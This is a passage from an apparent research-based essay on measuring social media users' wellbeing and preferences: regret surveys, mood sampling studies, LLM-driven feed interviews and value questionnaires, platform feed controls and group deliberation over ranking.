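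Video B looks much worse only because people saw it late at night. The platform could correct for this by comparing sessions at the same time of day, but it can't see every reason for regret, such as an essay the user still had to finish.

The platform could instead withhold a video from a random half of the sessions in which it would have appeared. But one video among dozens will rarely change the chance of regret much. If it raised that chance from 30% to 30.5%, the platform would need about 68,000 session ratings in each group to detect the effect, by the same rule of thumb as for comparing two posts.

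Session regret is more useful for testing a change that affects many posts at once, such as showing fewer recommended videos after the first 20 minutes. The platform can compare regret between users who get the change and users who don't, without estimating how much each post contributed. It could also test changes unrelated to ranking. Guo and colleagues suggest that apps ask people what they came for and adjust to the answer, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest reminding people of what they intended to do.

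### What a regret score can hide

Regret also depends on what happens later. If Ines watches travel videos the night before a job interview, she may regret them if she doesn't get the job and forget them if she does. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to ask people about regret because they thought people needed time to reflect. Ahmed and colleagues asked immediately and found no more or less regret in answers given up to an hour later. Neither study asked people about the same session again a week later.

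Guilt also complicates reports of regret. Someone who believes that all scrolling is idle may report regret after a pleasant and harmless break. One person told Ahmed and colleagues that they felt most regret when they knew they were avoiding a task at work. A ranking that penalized whatever people saw at such times would demote posts for regret that came from avoiding the task.

A session without regret may still have been worth very little. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, regret and meaningfulness were only weakly correlated (−0.18), which means that many sessions were low on both or high on both. A platform could reduce regret by making its feed so dull that people left after a minute.

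Surveys also miss regret about things people didn't do. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. If the feed never shows Ines that an old friend is playing a concert nearby, she can't report in that evening's survey that she regrets missing it.

### Elon Musk's "unregretted" time

Elon Musk has made regret part of X's stated goal. When the platform was still called Twitter, he said it should optimize for "unregretted true human user minutes", according to Gizmodo. Social Media Today reported that in January 2025 he said the goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds", and that negative posts increased total time spent but not unregretted time.

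There appears to be no published measure of this goal. Musk once asked Twitter users how their feeds compared with those of six months earlier. Gizmodo reported that 49.5% said better, 38.2% worse and 15.9% the same, which adds up to more than 100%. The poll counted only people who saw Musk's post and chose to vote, so it probably missed anyone who had regretted Twitter enough to leave.

The figure Musk published in January 2024 counted all the time users spent on X, whether or not they regretted it. Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*, gives it as a seven-day average of 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours. In X's published ranking formula, the closest thing to a measure of regret is the large negative weight on "not interested". But that button applies to a single post, and someone who regrets spending an hour on good posts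 has no reason to press it. X may run private surveys about regret, but outsiders can't use them to check whether X is meeting its goal.

Even with good data, maximizing unregretted time could increase regret. Suppose Ines spends 100 minutes a week on X and regrets 10 of them. If a new ranking keeps her there for 140 minutes and she regrets 42, her unregretted time rises from 90 to 98 minutes, but her regretted time more than quadruples. X would count that as progress unless it also subtracted the minutes she regretted. Time spent on X rose by nearly 40% between the start of 2026 and late November, according to data from the analytics firm SensorTower cited in EconoTimes' *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds* (2026). X hasn't said how much of the extra time people regretted.

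## Sampling people's experience during the day

In experience sampling, researchers ask people short questions several times a day about what they are doing and how they feel, usually for a week or more. They can then check whether people feel better or worse than usual around the times they use social media. In a regret survey, people instead judge a session after it ends.

For *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013) texted 82 people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, five times a day for two weeks, at random moments between 10 a.m. and midnight. Each text linked to five questions. People used sliders from 0 to 100 to report how they felt, how worried and how lonely they were, how much they had used Facebook since the last text, and how much they had talked to people face to face or by phone.

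Asking people on the spot how Facebook is making them feel relies less on memory than asking them on Sunday how it made them feel all week. To answer the Sunday question, they have to remember dozens of visits and average them, which the peak-end rule suggests people do badly.

### Comparing people with themselves

Repeated prompts also let researchers compare each person with themselves at other times, which can reverse a result. In Kross and colleagues' data, people who used Facebook more than others also had more direct contact with people (a correlation of 0.26). But when people used Facebook more than they usually did, they had less direct contact than usual (−0.24). These findings can both be true if sociable people do more of both overall, but time on Facebook replaces time with other people.

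To make the comparison, researchers subtract a person's own average from each of their reports of use. If Ines usually spends 20 minutes of each hour on social media and her brother spends five, an hour with 15 minutes of scrolling is a light one for her and a heavy one for him. The basic model is:

mood = baseline + effect × (use − usual use) + noise

The baseline is a person's usual mood, and the effect is how much their mood changes with each extra minute of use. Both can differ from person to person. The noise is everything else that affects mood, such as a bad night's sleep. Suppose Ines's baseline is 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her effect is −0.01 per minute. After 30 minutes more than usual, the model predicts a mood of 5.3. If she answers 6, the noise is 0.7.

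### When the average effect is zero

Suppose social media raises the mood of 20 people in a group of 100 by half a point, lowers the mood of another 20 by half a point, and does nothing for the other 60. The average effect is zero:

(20 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 0

Researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that social media made no difference, although it affects 40 people.

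Those 40 people are hard to identify because moods vary so much for other reasons. Suppose each person answers 40 prompts, half of them after using social media, and this other variation has a standard deviation of one point. The estimate of social media's effect on each person then has a standard error of about 0.32 points. The table shows the results if researchers count anyone with an estimate above 0.25 as helped and anyone below −0.25 as harmed.

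| | True number | Counted with 40 prompts each | Counted with 100 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| Unaffected | 60 | 42 | 52 |
| Harmed | 20 | 29 | 24 |

With 40 prompts, 13 of the 29 people who seem harmed are unaffected. Researchers often use models that pull uncertain estimates towards the group's average, which reduces these false alarms but overcorrects. In this example, such a model would count only about 13 people on each side.

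In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) recommend estimating the average effect and the spread of effects around it, then calculating the shares from a bell curve with those values. Here that would put 21% of people on each side, which is close to the truth, but it wouldn't identify who they are.

### How much mood changes with use

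The Dutch researchers whom Vuorre and colleagues criticize have done much of the work on differences between adolescents. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues prompted 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week, asking how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, the pupils felt neither better nor worse when they had used it, but Beyens and colleagues reported that 46% felt better after passive use, such as viewing posts or reading messages, and 10% felt worse.

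Vuorre and colleagues reanalysed the data, counting a change of at least 0.14 points on the seven-point scale as an effect. They could be confident of an effect for only one of the 63 pupils.

| After passive use | Original result | Reanalysis: these pupils | Reanalysis: wider population, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt better | 46% | 2% | 53% (36% to 69%) |
| No different | 44% | 0% | 24% (17% to 37%) |
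| Felt worse | 10% | 0% | 23% (8% to 39%) |
| Can't tell | | 98% | |

The reanalysis still supports the idea that people differ. But the share who feel worse could be anywhere from one in 12 to well over one in three, and a week of prompts can't show which pupils they are.

Studies of adults have found small average declines in mood. In Kross and colleagues' study, someone who rated their Facebook use 50 points higher on the slider felt about 4 points worse out of 100 at the end of that period. The decline was larger for people who had a lot of direct contact with others and absent for those who had little. Kross and colleagues suggest that meeting people may prompt more comparisons with them, or make those comparisons hurt more.

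For *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (2024), Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht prompted 252 American Twitter users to answer surveys five times a day for a week in 2021. When people had used Twitter in the past half hour, their wellbeing was 0.10 standard deviations lower than at other times. By comparison, it was 0.15 higher when they had talked to someone in person. They also reported more outrage (0.19) and boredom (0.22) when they had used Twitter, but a stronger sense of belonging (0.11). The rise in outrage fits the later audit of Twitter, in which the ranked feed contained angrier political posts than the chronological one.

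The largest recent study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), used one questionnaire each evening instead of several prompts a day. It collected 44,211 responses from 479 Dutch adolescents over 100 days in 2023. On days when the adolescents used social media more than usual, they were slightly less happy (a standardized effect of −0.08), less satisfied with themselves (−0.09) and less close to their friends (−0.06). An extra hour and a half of use was associated with a drop in happiness of about one point out of 100.

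Van der Wal and colleagues report that social media lowered happiness for 64% of the adolescents and raised it for 11%. The 64% is less certain than it looks because they counted any effect below −0.05 as negative, and the average effect was −0.08. Pulling uncertain estimates towards that average moves many of them past the cut-off.

The differences between platforms are more useful for thinking about feeds:

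| Platform | Happiness | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.17 |

TikTok, YouTube and Instagram mainly show ranked recommendations, while people use WhatsApp and Snapchat largely to message people they know. This suggests feeds may be worse for mood than messages, but the platforms differ in many other ways, and people may already be in different moods when they open them.

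What happens during time online probably matters too. *Rethinking social media metrics* (2026) reports that, in a diary study of university students, whether students' online interactions were positive or negative predicted their wellbeing that day.

### The dispute about passive use

Reading a feed is mostly passive, so whether passive use makes people feel worse matters for ranking. Many researchers have theorized that it does, because looking at other people's polished lives causes envy, while posting and messaging bring support. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey-based studies and found that most didn't support this theory.

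The newer studies' results also conflict. The pupils in Beyens and colleagues' study felt better, on average, when they had been looking at other people's Instagram posts. On Twitter, scrolling down the feed was associated with a drop in wellbeing of 0.08 standard deviations. Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, prompted 154 Canadian adolescents four times a day for two weeks. Browsing predicted stronger negative emotions at the next prompt, but posting did not.

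Part of the disagreement is about what counts as passive use. Of the 40 studies that Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed, 36 used a definition of their own. Beyens and colleagues counted reading a WhatsApp message from a friend as passive, while Colasante and colleagues asked about "browsing social media". The studies also measured different feelings. Beyens and colleagues asked how happy people were at that moment, but Colasante and colleagues asked about the most bothersome negative emotion since the last prompt. A person could be happy when prompted and still have felt miserable an hour earlier.

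The distinction between active and passive use may not explain much, even when the definitions are the same. *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Well-Being* (2024) drew on 34,930 answers from 387 adolescents and reports that the two kinds of use very rarely affected the same person differently. A platform that wants to improve people's moods would probably learn more from what they saw than from whether they replied to it.

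### What the timing of prompts shows about cause

People may feel worse because they used social media, or use it because they feel worse. Researchers try to separate these explanations by testing whether social media use between two prompts predicts mood at the second, after adjusting for mood at the first. Suppose Ines rates her mood 6 at noon on two different days. On the day she spends the next three hours on Facebook, her mood falls to 5, and on the other day it stays at 6. A bad morning can't explain the difference, because she felt the same at noon on both days. But an unpleasant phone call at one o'clock could have both lowered her mood and led her to use Facebook.

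Kross and colleagues found that Facebook use predicted a worse mood. Loneliness predicted later Facebook use, but mood didn't. People reported their Facebook use and mood on the same form, so someone who felt low might have overestimated how much they had scrolled.

Phone logs avoid that problem. *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) combined logs with nearly 12,000 answers from three samples in Spain and the Netherlands. People felt worse and lonelier after an hour in which they used social media more than usual, and when they felt lonely, they used it more in the following hour. These links were weak, with standardized effects between 0 and 0.08.

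Colasante and colleagues also found that browsing came before negative emotions, not the other way round. The effect appeared at the next prompt, about three hours later, but not in answers about the same period. They suggest that adolescents may feel bad later because browsing puts them behind on their homework. If so, a platform that asked about mood right after users saw a post would miss the harm, and changing the order of the posts might not reduce it.

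The Twitter and 100-day studies provide weaker evidence about whether social media use affects people's feelings or the reverse. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked about Twitter use and emotions over the same half hour, and they acknowledge that outrage might have led people to open Twitter. Van der Wal and colleagues asked each evening about the whole day, so a day at home with flu could have caused both the unhappiness and the scrolling. To rule out such causes, researchers would have to change people's feeds or their use at random.

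### Posts that make people sad but are worth seeing

Proving that a post affects people's mood wouldn't show whether they want to see it. As with the war footage, Ines may want to see a post that makes her feel worse. If she learns from a post that her old teacher has died, her mood will fall, but she may be glad she saw it in time to go to the funeral. If the platform ranked posts by their effect on her mood, it would put that post below a funny cat video.

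Experience sampling measures something close to Kahneman's experienced utility, so it can be especially misleading about news. Twitter users reported more outrage than usual (0.14 standard deviations) when they had gone there for information. Some may have read misleading posts they would have preferred to avoid, and others may have learned of a real injustice and thought anger was the right response, but their mood scores would be the same.

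A platform would also have to choose which feeling to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues estimate that social media harmed about one adolescent in seven on one measure while helping them on another. For example, someone might feel closer to friends but less happy. The platform would need some judgment from that person on whether this is a good exchange.

One remedy is to add a second question to some prompts, such as "Are you glad you saw what you saw?" If people feel worse after a kind of post and also wish they hadn't seen it, the platform has a fairly strong reason to show it less. If they feel worse but are glad they saw it, mood alone is a poor reason to hide it.

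### What a ranking system could use

A prompt records that Ines felt bad at three o'clock, but researchers need logs to know which posts she had seen. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* describes a trial run in which adolescents answer three surveys a day for two weeks and give researchers copies of the data that platforms hold about them. The researchers plan to use this approach to link mood to the videos people viewed. A platform already has the logs and would only need to add the prompts.

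Effects for each person would still be hard to estimate. In the Dutch pupils' data, the noise in mood was about one point on the seven-point scale. Suppose a platform wants to know how videos about dieting affect Ines, and half of her prompts follow such videos. The table uses the earlier rule of thumb, that an effect should be twice its standard error, and assumes she gets six prompts a day and answers 80% of them.

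| Effect on Ines's mood | Answers needed | Days of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 | 13 |
| 0.2 points | 400 | 83 |
| 0.1 points | 1,600 | 333 |

A small effect might change before the platform had detected it. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, followed 297 adolescents through two three-week rounds of prompts, six months apart. Adolescents who were happier than others in the first round were usually happier in the second too (a correlation of 0.73). But the estimated effect of social media on a person's happiness in the first round barely predicted the effect in the second (0.11).

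Some of that instability must be noise. If half the variation in each round's estimates were noise, even perfectly stable effects would correlate at only 0.5 between rounds. The Netherlands also went through its first Covid lockdown between the rounds, and the researchers measured social media use slightly differently in the second round. Still, if feeds seem to upset someone in November, a platform shouldn't assume that person will react the same way in June.

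Vuorre and colleagues also warn that differences between people's estimated effects may come from their circumstances, just as a video can seem regrettable only because people saw it late at night. If Ines scrolls on sunny lunch breaks and her brother scrolls in hospital waiting rooms, his mood will be lower than hers after scrolling, whatever the posts are.

Pooling many people's answers is more promising. A platform could show some posts at random, to separate their effect on mood from that of people's circumstances, and then train a survey-prediction model to estimate how different kinds of posts affect mood. The platform could also use reported mood to evaluate a new ranking without including mood in the ranking formula.

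A platform can study far fewer people if it compares each person's mood with their own earlier mood. Suppose a new ranking raises average mood by 0.05 points and each person answers 30 prompts. If moods vary as they did among the Dutch pupils, the platform would need about 2,100 people in each group to detect the rise. If everyone also answered 30 prompts before the change, and their baselines stayed the same, it would need only about 220 per group. Baselines drift, so the real number would be in between.

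X, Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Kuaishou and Pinterest have described ranking feeds by engagement, by survey answers about single posts, or by both. None of those descriptions includes moods sampled during the day. Kuaishou's question about satisfaction comes closest, but it is about the video, not the person's mood. These companies could be using mood data without disclosing it.

### Missed prompts and the effect of being asked

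This method takes a lot of participants' time. Beyens and colleagues sent pupils 42 two-minute surveys in a week, which would take 84 minutes to answer in full. Van der Wal and colleagues asked at least 34 questions every evening for 100 days and paid €1 for each completed diary. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, a plan for studying Australia's minimum age for social media, proposes a shorter schedule of three prompts a day for five days, with about half an hour of questions in total.

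People in these studies respond far more often than users shown surveys in a feed, only about 2% of whom answer. Kross and colleagues got answers to 84% of their texts, and Colasante and colleagues to 72% of their prompts. But these were volunteers, and the researchers usually paid them. Even so, Pouwels and colleagues' response rate fell from 77% in the first round to 58% in the second. If a platform sent ordinary users six prompts a day, very few would probably keep answering for long.

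People may also miss more prompts at the moments that matter most. Suppose the feed upsets Ines one time in five, and she answers 80% of prompts when she is calm but only 40% when she is upset. She will then report being upset in about 11% of her answers, even though the true rate is 20%. Comparing her answers only with each other doesn't correct this, because the missing answers are also hers.

The questions may change people's behaviour or answers. Over the two weeks of Colasante and colleagues' study, adolescents reported less and less browsing and slightly stronger negative emotions. They may have started to notice how much they scrolled and how they felt, or got tired of the survey and ticked fewer boxes. The pupils in Beyens and colleagues' week-long study became slightly happier. Both teams allowed for these trends in their analysis, but neither had a comparison group that received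 fewer prompts, so they could not tell whether the questions had caused the trends.

Participants can also learn which answers lead to more questions. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues gave people who said they hadn't used Twitter enough filler questions to make their survey just as long, so nobody could save time by denying they had used it.

A platform could measure how being prompted affects people's use of the app by sending one prompt a day to some randomly chosen users and five a day to others. It could also reduce the burden on each person by sending one prompt to each of 40,000 people instead of 40 prompts to each of 1,000. This could still show whether a new ranking improved the average mood, but the platform could no longer compare the same person's answers at different times.

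## Interviews and value questionnaires that produce a feed

Mood prompts and surveys about posts both ask many small questions and use a model to predict the answers they don't collect. A platform could instead ask Ines at length what she wants from her feed, turn her answers into written instructions, and have a language model apply them to every post.

This removes the coverage problem. Nine interview answers can apply to a post published a minute ago, but Ines would need more than a year to answer nine survey questions at Kuaishou's rates.

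The difficulty now is interpreting what users say. If a language model misinterprets what Ines means by "nasty", it will repeat the mistake on post after post, and she may never find out what it removed. By contrast, tapping the wrong answer under one video hardly affects a model trained on thousands of answers.

### How an interview becomes a feed

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, built an interviewer that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to design feeds of Bluesky posts. They argue that people want custom feeds but can't foresee all the decisions a feed requires. Someone who asks for funny posts may not think to say how much sarcasm is too much.

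The model interviews users one question at a time, in three stages. The first covers the purpose of the feed, such as learning something or winding down. The second covers which related topics belong in the feed and which would spoil it, and the third covers the tone or level of detail the posts should have. Users mark each answer as "mildly preferred", "preferred" or "essential". The model moves on from each stage when it has enough information, ideally after two or three questions.

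The model then writes a specification, which the user can correct. The specification lists which kinds of posts should score between 0.8 and 1, which should score lower, and which should score 0. The system first discards posts on irrelevant topics, then scores the rest and puts the highest-scoring first. It ignores engagement, the age of the post and who wrote it.

Popowski and colleagues separated the two steps because a single prompt gave high scores to posts on topics the user had ruled out when those posts had other qualities the user liked. A weighted sum has the same weakness. The first step works like the gate that Li and Gao tested.

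### A wish, a rule and a repair

Suppose Ines tells the interviewer, "I want football news, but nothing nasty." The model turns this into a rule that gives high scores to informative posts about football and 0 to any post containing insults. The table shows how three posts would score under this rule and under a corrected one.

| Post | First rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Saturday's match | 0.9 | 0.9 |
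| Sneering remark about the referee | 0 | 0 |
| Article on the abuse of referees, quoting some of it | 0 | 0.9 |

The first rule fails on the article because Ines wants to know that people abuse referees, even though she doesn't want to watch them do it. The interviewer could find this out by asking, "Should the feed also leave out posts that report on abuse?" If she says no, the corrected rule gives 0 only to posts whose authors are themselves insulting someone.

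Some of the questions in the study clarified vague requests like this. One participant asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked which region that meant. The participant said northeast Ohio and liked the local focus of the resulting feed, while the feed from the original description contained irrelevant weather alerts. Another wanted scores and injury reports from "different sports" and got mostly soccer until the interviewer asked which leagues mattered.

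The interviewer doesn't look at the available posts, so it has to anticipate these cases from general knowledge of what people post. A platform could improve on this by writing two plausible versions of Ines's rule, finding a real post that the two versions score differently, and asking her about that post.

### What 400 people preferred

Popowski and colleagues tested the interviewer on 400 Americans who regularly used X. Everyone first wrote a short description of a feed they would like. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description, with advice to consider the topics the interviewer asks about. The researchers built two feeds for each person from up to 20,000 Bluesky posts and showed them side by side in random order.

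Of the people who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their first description, and 23% had no preference. Of those who instead received advice on what to consider and wrote a second description, 33% preferred the second feed, 28% preferred the first, and 37% had no preference. The advice therefore achieved little without the interview questions. Several people in this second group said their two feeds were similar because they had barely changed their description.

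Participants also rated the top 20 posts in each feed. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. This is a modest gain of about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post in every 20. Some people may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

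An interview can also make a feed too narrow. Many of the users who preferred their first feed said the interview feed was repetitive or lacked variety. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview, probably because the extra preferences diluted the main one and there weren't enough posts that satisfied them all.

An earlier study of 102 people used a version of the interviewer that did less to avoid excessive detail. Participants approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds and 60% of those in the other feeds. But only slightly more people preferred the interview feed overall (40%, against 38% for the other), perhaps because some found the interview feed monotonous. The system couldn't act on a request for a balanced mixture, because it scores each post separately.

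Neither study compared the interview feeds with the feeds people normally use. The results show that an interview improves on a short description, but not that people would give up X's ranking for an interview feed.

### Ranking by a questionnaire about values

A standard questionnaire is another way to learn about a person in detail. The first experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* used a 57-item psychology questionnaire that measures how important a person considers each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. A post's score is again a weighted sum, here of its 19 ratings. Each weight, between −1 and 1, reflects how much the user wants to see that value. Suppose Ines's weights are 1 for caring, −0.5 for achievement and 0 for everything else. A post about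 neighbours who mended a widow's roof, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, scores 4. A boast about a charity run, rated 2 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores −1.

Ranking feeds with value questionnaires could take much less computation than ranking them with interviews, because a post's value ratings are the same for every user. If a million people each had 1,000 candidate posts and their own written rule, a language model would have to make a billion judgments. With value ratings, the model rates each post only once, and simple arithmetic then produces each user's ranking.

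The researchers tested whether 141 people could recognize the value used to rank a feed. They reordered posts from each person's X feed by one of that person's most important values, placed the result beside X's usual ranking, and asked which feed contained more of the value. People chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%.

Accuracy varied by value. People were right 89.7% of the time for caring, 62% for freedom to choose one's own actions, and 47.1% for avoiding upsetting or harming others. This may be because kindness is easier to see in a post than its author's effort not to upset anyone.

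In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more. For the 47 people who could move all 19, the correlation between their questionnaire results and their slider settings averaged 0.39. The questionnaire results therefore account for only about 15% of the variation in the settings, and even that may be too high, because these people filled in the questionnaire just before setting the sliders. A platform that wants to know which values belong in Ines's feed should ask her what she wants in the feed rather than what she values in general.

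The reordered feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06), which the researchers take as evidence that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. That is weak evidence, since shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation of about zero.

### The Alexandria library

Nineteen general values may not include the one a user has in mind. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers 78 values through a browser extension for X. Users choose which values to raise or lower in their feeds, and by how much.

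Kolluri and colleagues began with 145 values from six published lists, some about life in general and some about social media. They removed those that a model couldn't judge from the content of one post, such as "diversity of content", which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, using a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold.

The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's ranked feed, and a language model labels each chosen value as absent, weak or strong in each post. The model's labels matched human raters' judgments about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. Reordering the posts takes five to ten seconds. Users can't add posts that X's ranking left out, whereas Popowski and colleagues' system searched thousands of posts without regard to engagement.

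In an experiment with 257 people, 44 had the whole library and the others had only one of the six lists. The 44 set weights for about half of the library's values on average. They tended to raise "cheerful" and "usefulness" and to lower spam and "adherence to norms". Many values appealed only to a minority, which Kolluri and colleagues see as a reason to offer so many. In a smaller study, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list.

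The list people were given also changed what they asked for. People with a single list that included "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among those with the whole library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that library users chose more specific values, such as compassion or tolerance, instead. If so, the library helped them say what they meant. But a platform that offered only the shorter list would have concluded that its users strongly wanted posts about equality.

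### Plain-language controls on large platforms

Meta has begun to let people describe what they want in their own words. In February 2026 its text-based network, Threads, introduced "Dear Algo", which takes requests that people post publicly. A private version followed in June. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of their predicted interests and lets them edit it. It began with Reels in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026.

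Language models made this list possible. According to an account from Instagram in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the recommendation system already placed similar posts close together, but recorded their positions only as numbers. A language model can now name a cluster of posts, for example "men's fashion".

Facebook introduced its own version in October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* that Facebook may ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". This adds a small element of the interview to an ordinary feed. For example, if someone rejects a cousin's post about a new convertible, Facebook can ask whether they object to posts from the cousin or posts about cars.

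These controls still leave much of the decision to the platform. Instagram's control doesn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). Facebook combines people's requests with signals such as viewing time, and its announcement gave no formula for weighting them, according to *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Postoria.

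Platforms have their own reasons to offer such controls. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes them as a way to boost engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume. The controls can still help Ines, but a platform with this aim may act faster on requests that keep her watching than on those that would shorten her visits.

### Who would sit through an interview

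Popowski and colleagues paid participants $11 for about 40 minutes of work, including writing the first description and rating 40 posts. People who did the interview reported less frustration than those who wrote a second description alone, though some of them complained that the interviewer was slow. Unpaid users may be less patient, and at most a few percent of them use ordinary controls.

An interview produces nothing for someone who declines it, whereas a survey-prediction model can estimate the opinions of people who never answer. The platform could draft a specification from that person's behaviour and invite them to correct it, much as Instagram does with its list of topics. But anyone who never opened the draft would still get a feed based on engagement. One advantage of interviews is that a bad one spoils only one person's feed, while a bad choice made for a whole community affects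 everyone in it.

### How long an answer lasts

Each participant in Popowski and colleagues' study judged the feeds in the same session, so nobody knows whether participants would have liked the feeds a month later. Detailed requests probably go out of date sooner than general ones. Ines will stop wanting videos about slates once she has mended her roof, but she may care about kindness for decades. However, her values are less useful for choosing among today's posts.

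Threads deals with this by making requests temporary. Users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days (Сизов, 2026, *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*). That suits someone who wants a break from stressful news, but someone trying to give up betting would have to repeat the request every week, including when their resolve is weakest. Letting users set an end date, or none, would serve both.

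### Whether the interviewer steers the answer

Participants often repeated the interviewer's examples, and some copied and pasted them. Reusing an example saves effort, and people may recognize something in it that they wanted but couldn't put into words. They may also accept a suggestion because it sounds reasonable. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions shape preferences as well as helping people express them.

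Ratings of individual posts support this. People who had done the interview rated the posts from their first descriptions lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think the interview made people more exacting. If it also gave them new standards, the feed built to meet those standards had an advantage in the comparison.

A platform could measure how much an interviewer's examples steer users' answers by varying the examples at random. If people who hear "breaking news" as an example ask for it much more often than people who hear "local history", their answers depend heavily on the interviewer. Regulators or outside researchers might want to see the results, since a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to suggest whatever people watch longest.

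Other people can also influence what users ask for. Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, encourages musicians to get their fans to use the new controls on Instagram, Threads and TikTok so that the musicians reach more people. A fan who does this may want to see more of the band or may only be doing it a favour, and the platform receives the same request either way.

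## Asking groups of people to decide what feeds should promote

Interviewing Ines produces a feed that suits her. Some researchers want groups of people to decide part of what everyone's feed promotes, by pooling survey answers, voting, or meeting to hear evidence and argue about it. Deliberative elicitation means asking people for a judgment after such a meeting.

The case for asking groups rests on three claims: one person's feed affects other people, some of what people want from feeds is a shared good rather than a private preference, and people think differently after a discussion. A quick vote might be enough to deal with the first two. Only the claim about discussion justifies the expense of bringing people together.

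### One person's feed affects other people

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking changes what people post as well as what they see. People learn which posts spread, and what is available to everyone gradually changes. If most of Ines's neighbours reply to sneers about the referee, local people will write more of them. Ines can ask not to see them, but the person who explained how to mend a roof may have stopped posting.

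Her neighbours also affect her feed more directly. *Community by Design* (2025) points out that even simple, transparent methods, such as sorting posts by positive reactions, use other people's behaviour to decide what one person sees.

Aviv Ovadya argues in *Towards Platform Democracy*, a 2021 Belfer Center working paper, that giving individuals more settings won't solve collective problems. Few people change their settings, and those most likely to fall into extremism often seek out communities that encourage it.

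The objection is that people lose some choice over their own feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* notes that some people want to see misinformation so they can talk about it with friends and family who see it. A rule that removed it for everyone would deny them that choice. But the effects of feeds on other people don't justify a common rule for everything. They give a town a reason to decide how much the ranking should reward sneering, but not to decide whether Ines sees concrete kitchens or flowered wallpaper.

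### Goods that nobody can click on

People may want public debate that supports democracy, but *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that clicks don't express that wish. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 residents would lose 1 point to boredom by reading a dull report on the council's budget. Each reader makes the council slightly more careful, which is worth 0.001 points to every resident. Someone who reads the report alone loses 0.999 points overall, but if everyone reads it, each resident gains 10 points and loses 1, for a net gain of 9. Residents could therefore truthfully say that the report wasn't worth their time and still vote for a feed that showed it to everyone.

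A majority can also vote for things that benefit only itself. If 60% of the town likes football and votes for more of it, the other 40% lose space in their feeds and get nothing in return. Someone looking only at the vote count couldn't distinguish this from the budget report.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, offers minorities some protection. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) use a standard called justified representation in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. If n people choose k items, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same item must include at least one person who approves of a chosen item.

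Suppose 100 people choose five posts, so justified representation protects groups of 20 or more. Sixty people approve of five football posts, and 40 approve of two gardening posts. Choosing the posts with the most approvals would fill all five places with football, while justified representation requires at least one gardening post. A stricter version, in which each chosen post must represent about the same number of people, would require two, though neither version guarantees a post to a group of 15.

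Hafid and colleagues compared ways of choosing a few representative opinions from real online deliberations. No method was best on every democratic criterion, and the researchers warn that methods designed to find consensus can leave out minority views.

### Discussion changes what people think

In 2020 a citizens' assembly of 42 Canadians, chosen by lot, began discussing how to deal with false information and harmful speech online. Johnson and MacLeod (2026), in *That Time When 42 Random Canadians Tried to Fix the Internet*, describe how one member, the software developer Fauzia Bajwa, arrived opposed to online anonymity. She changed her mind after other members explained why they had to hide their identities, in some cases for their safety. She would not have learned their reasons by answering a survey about her own feed.

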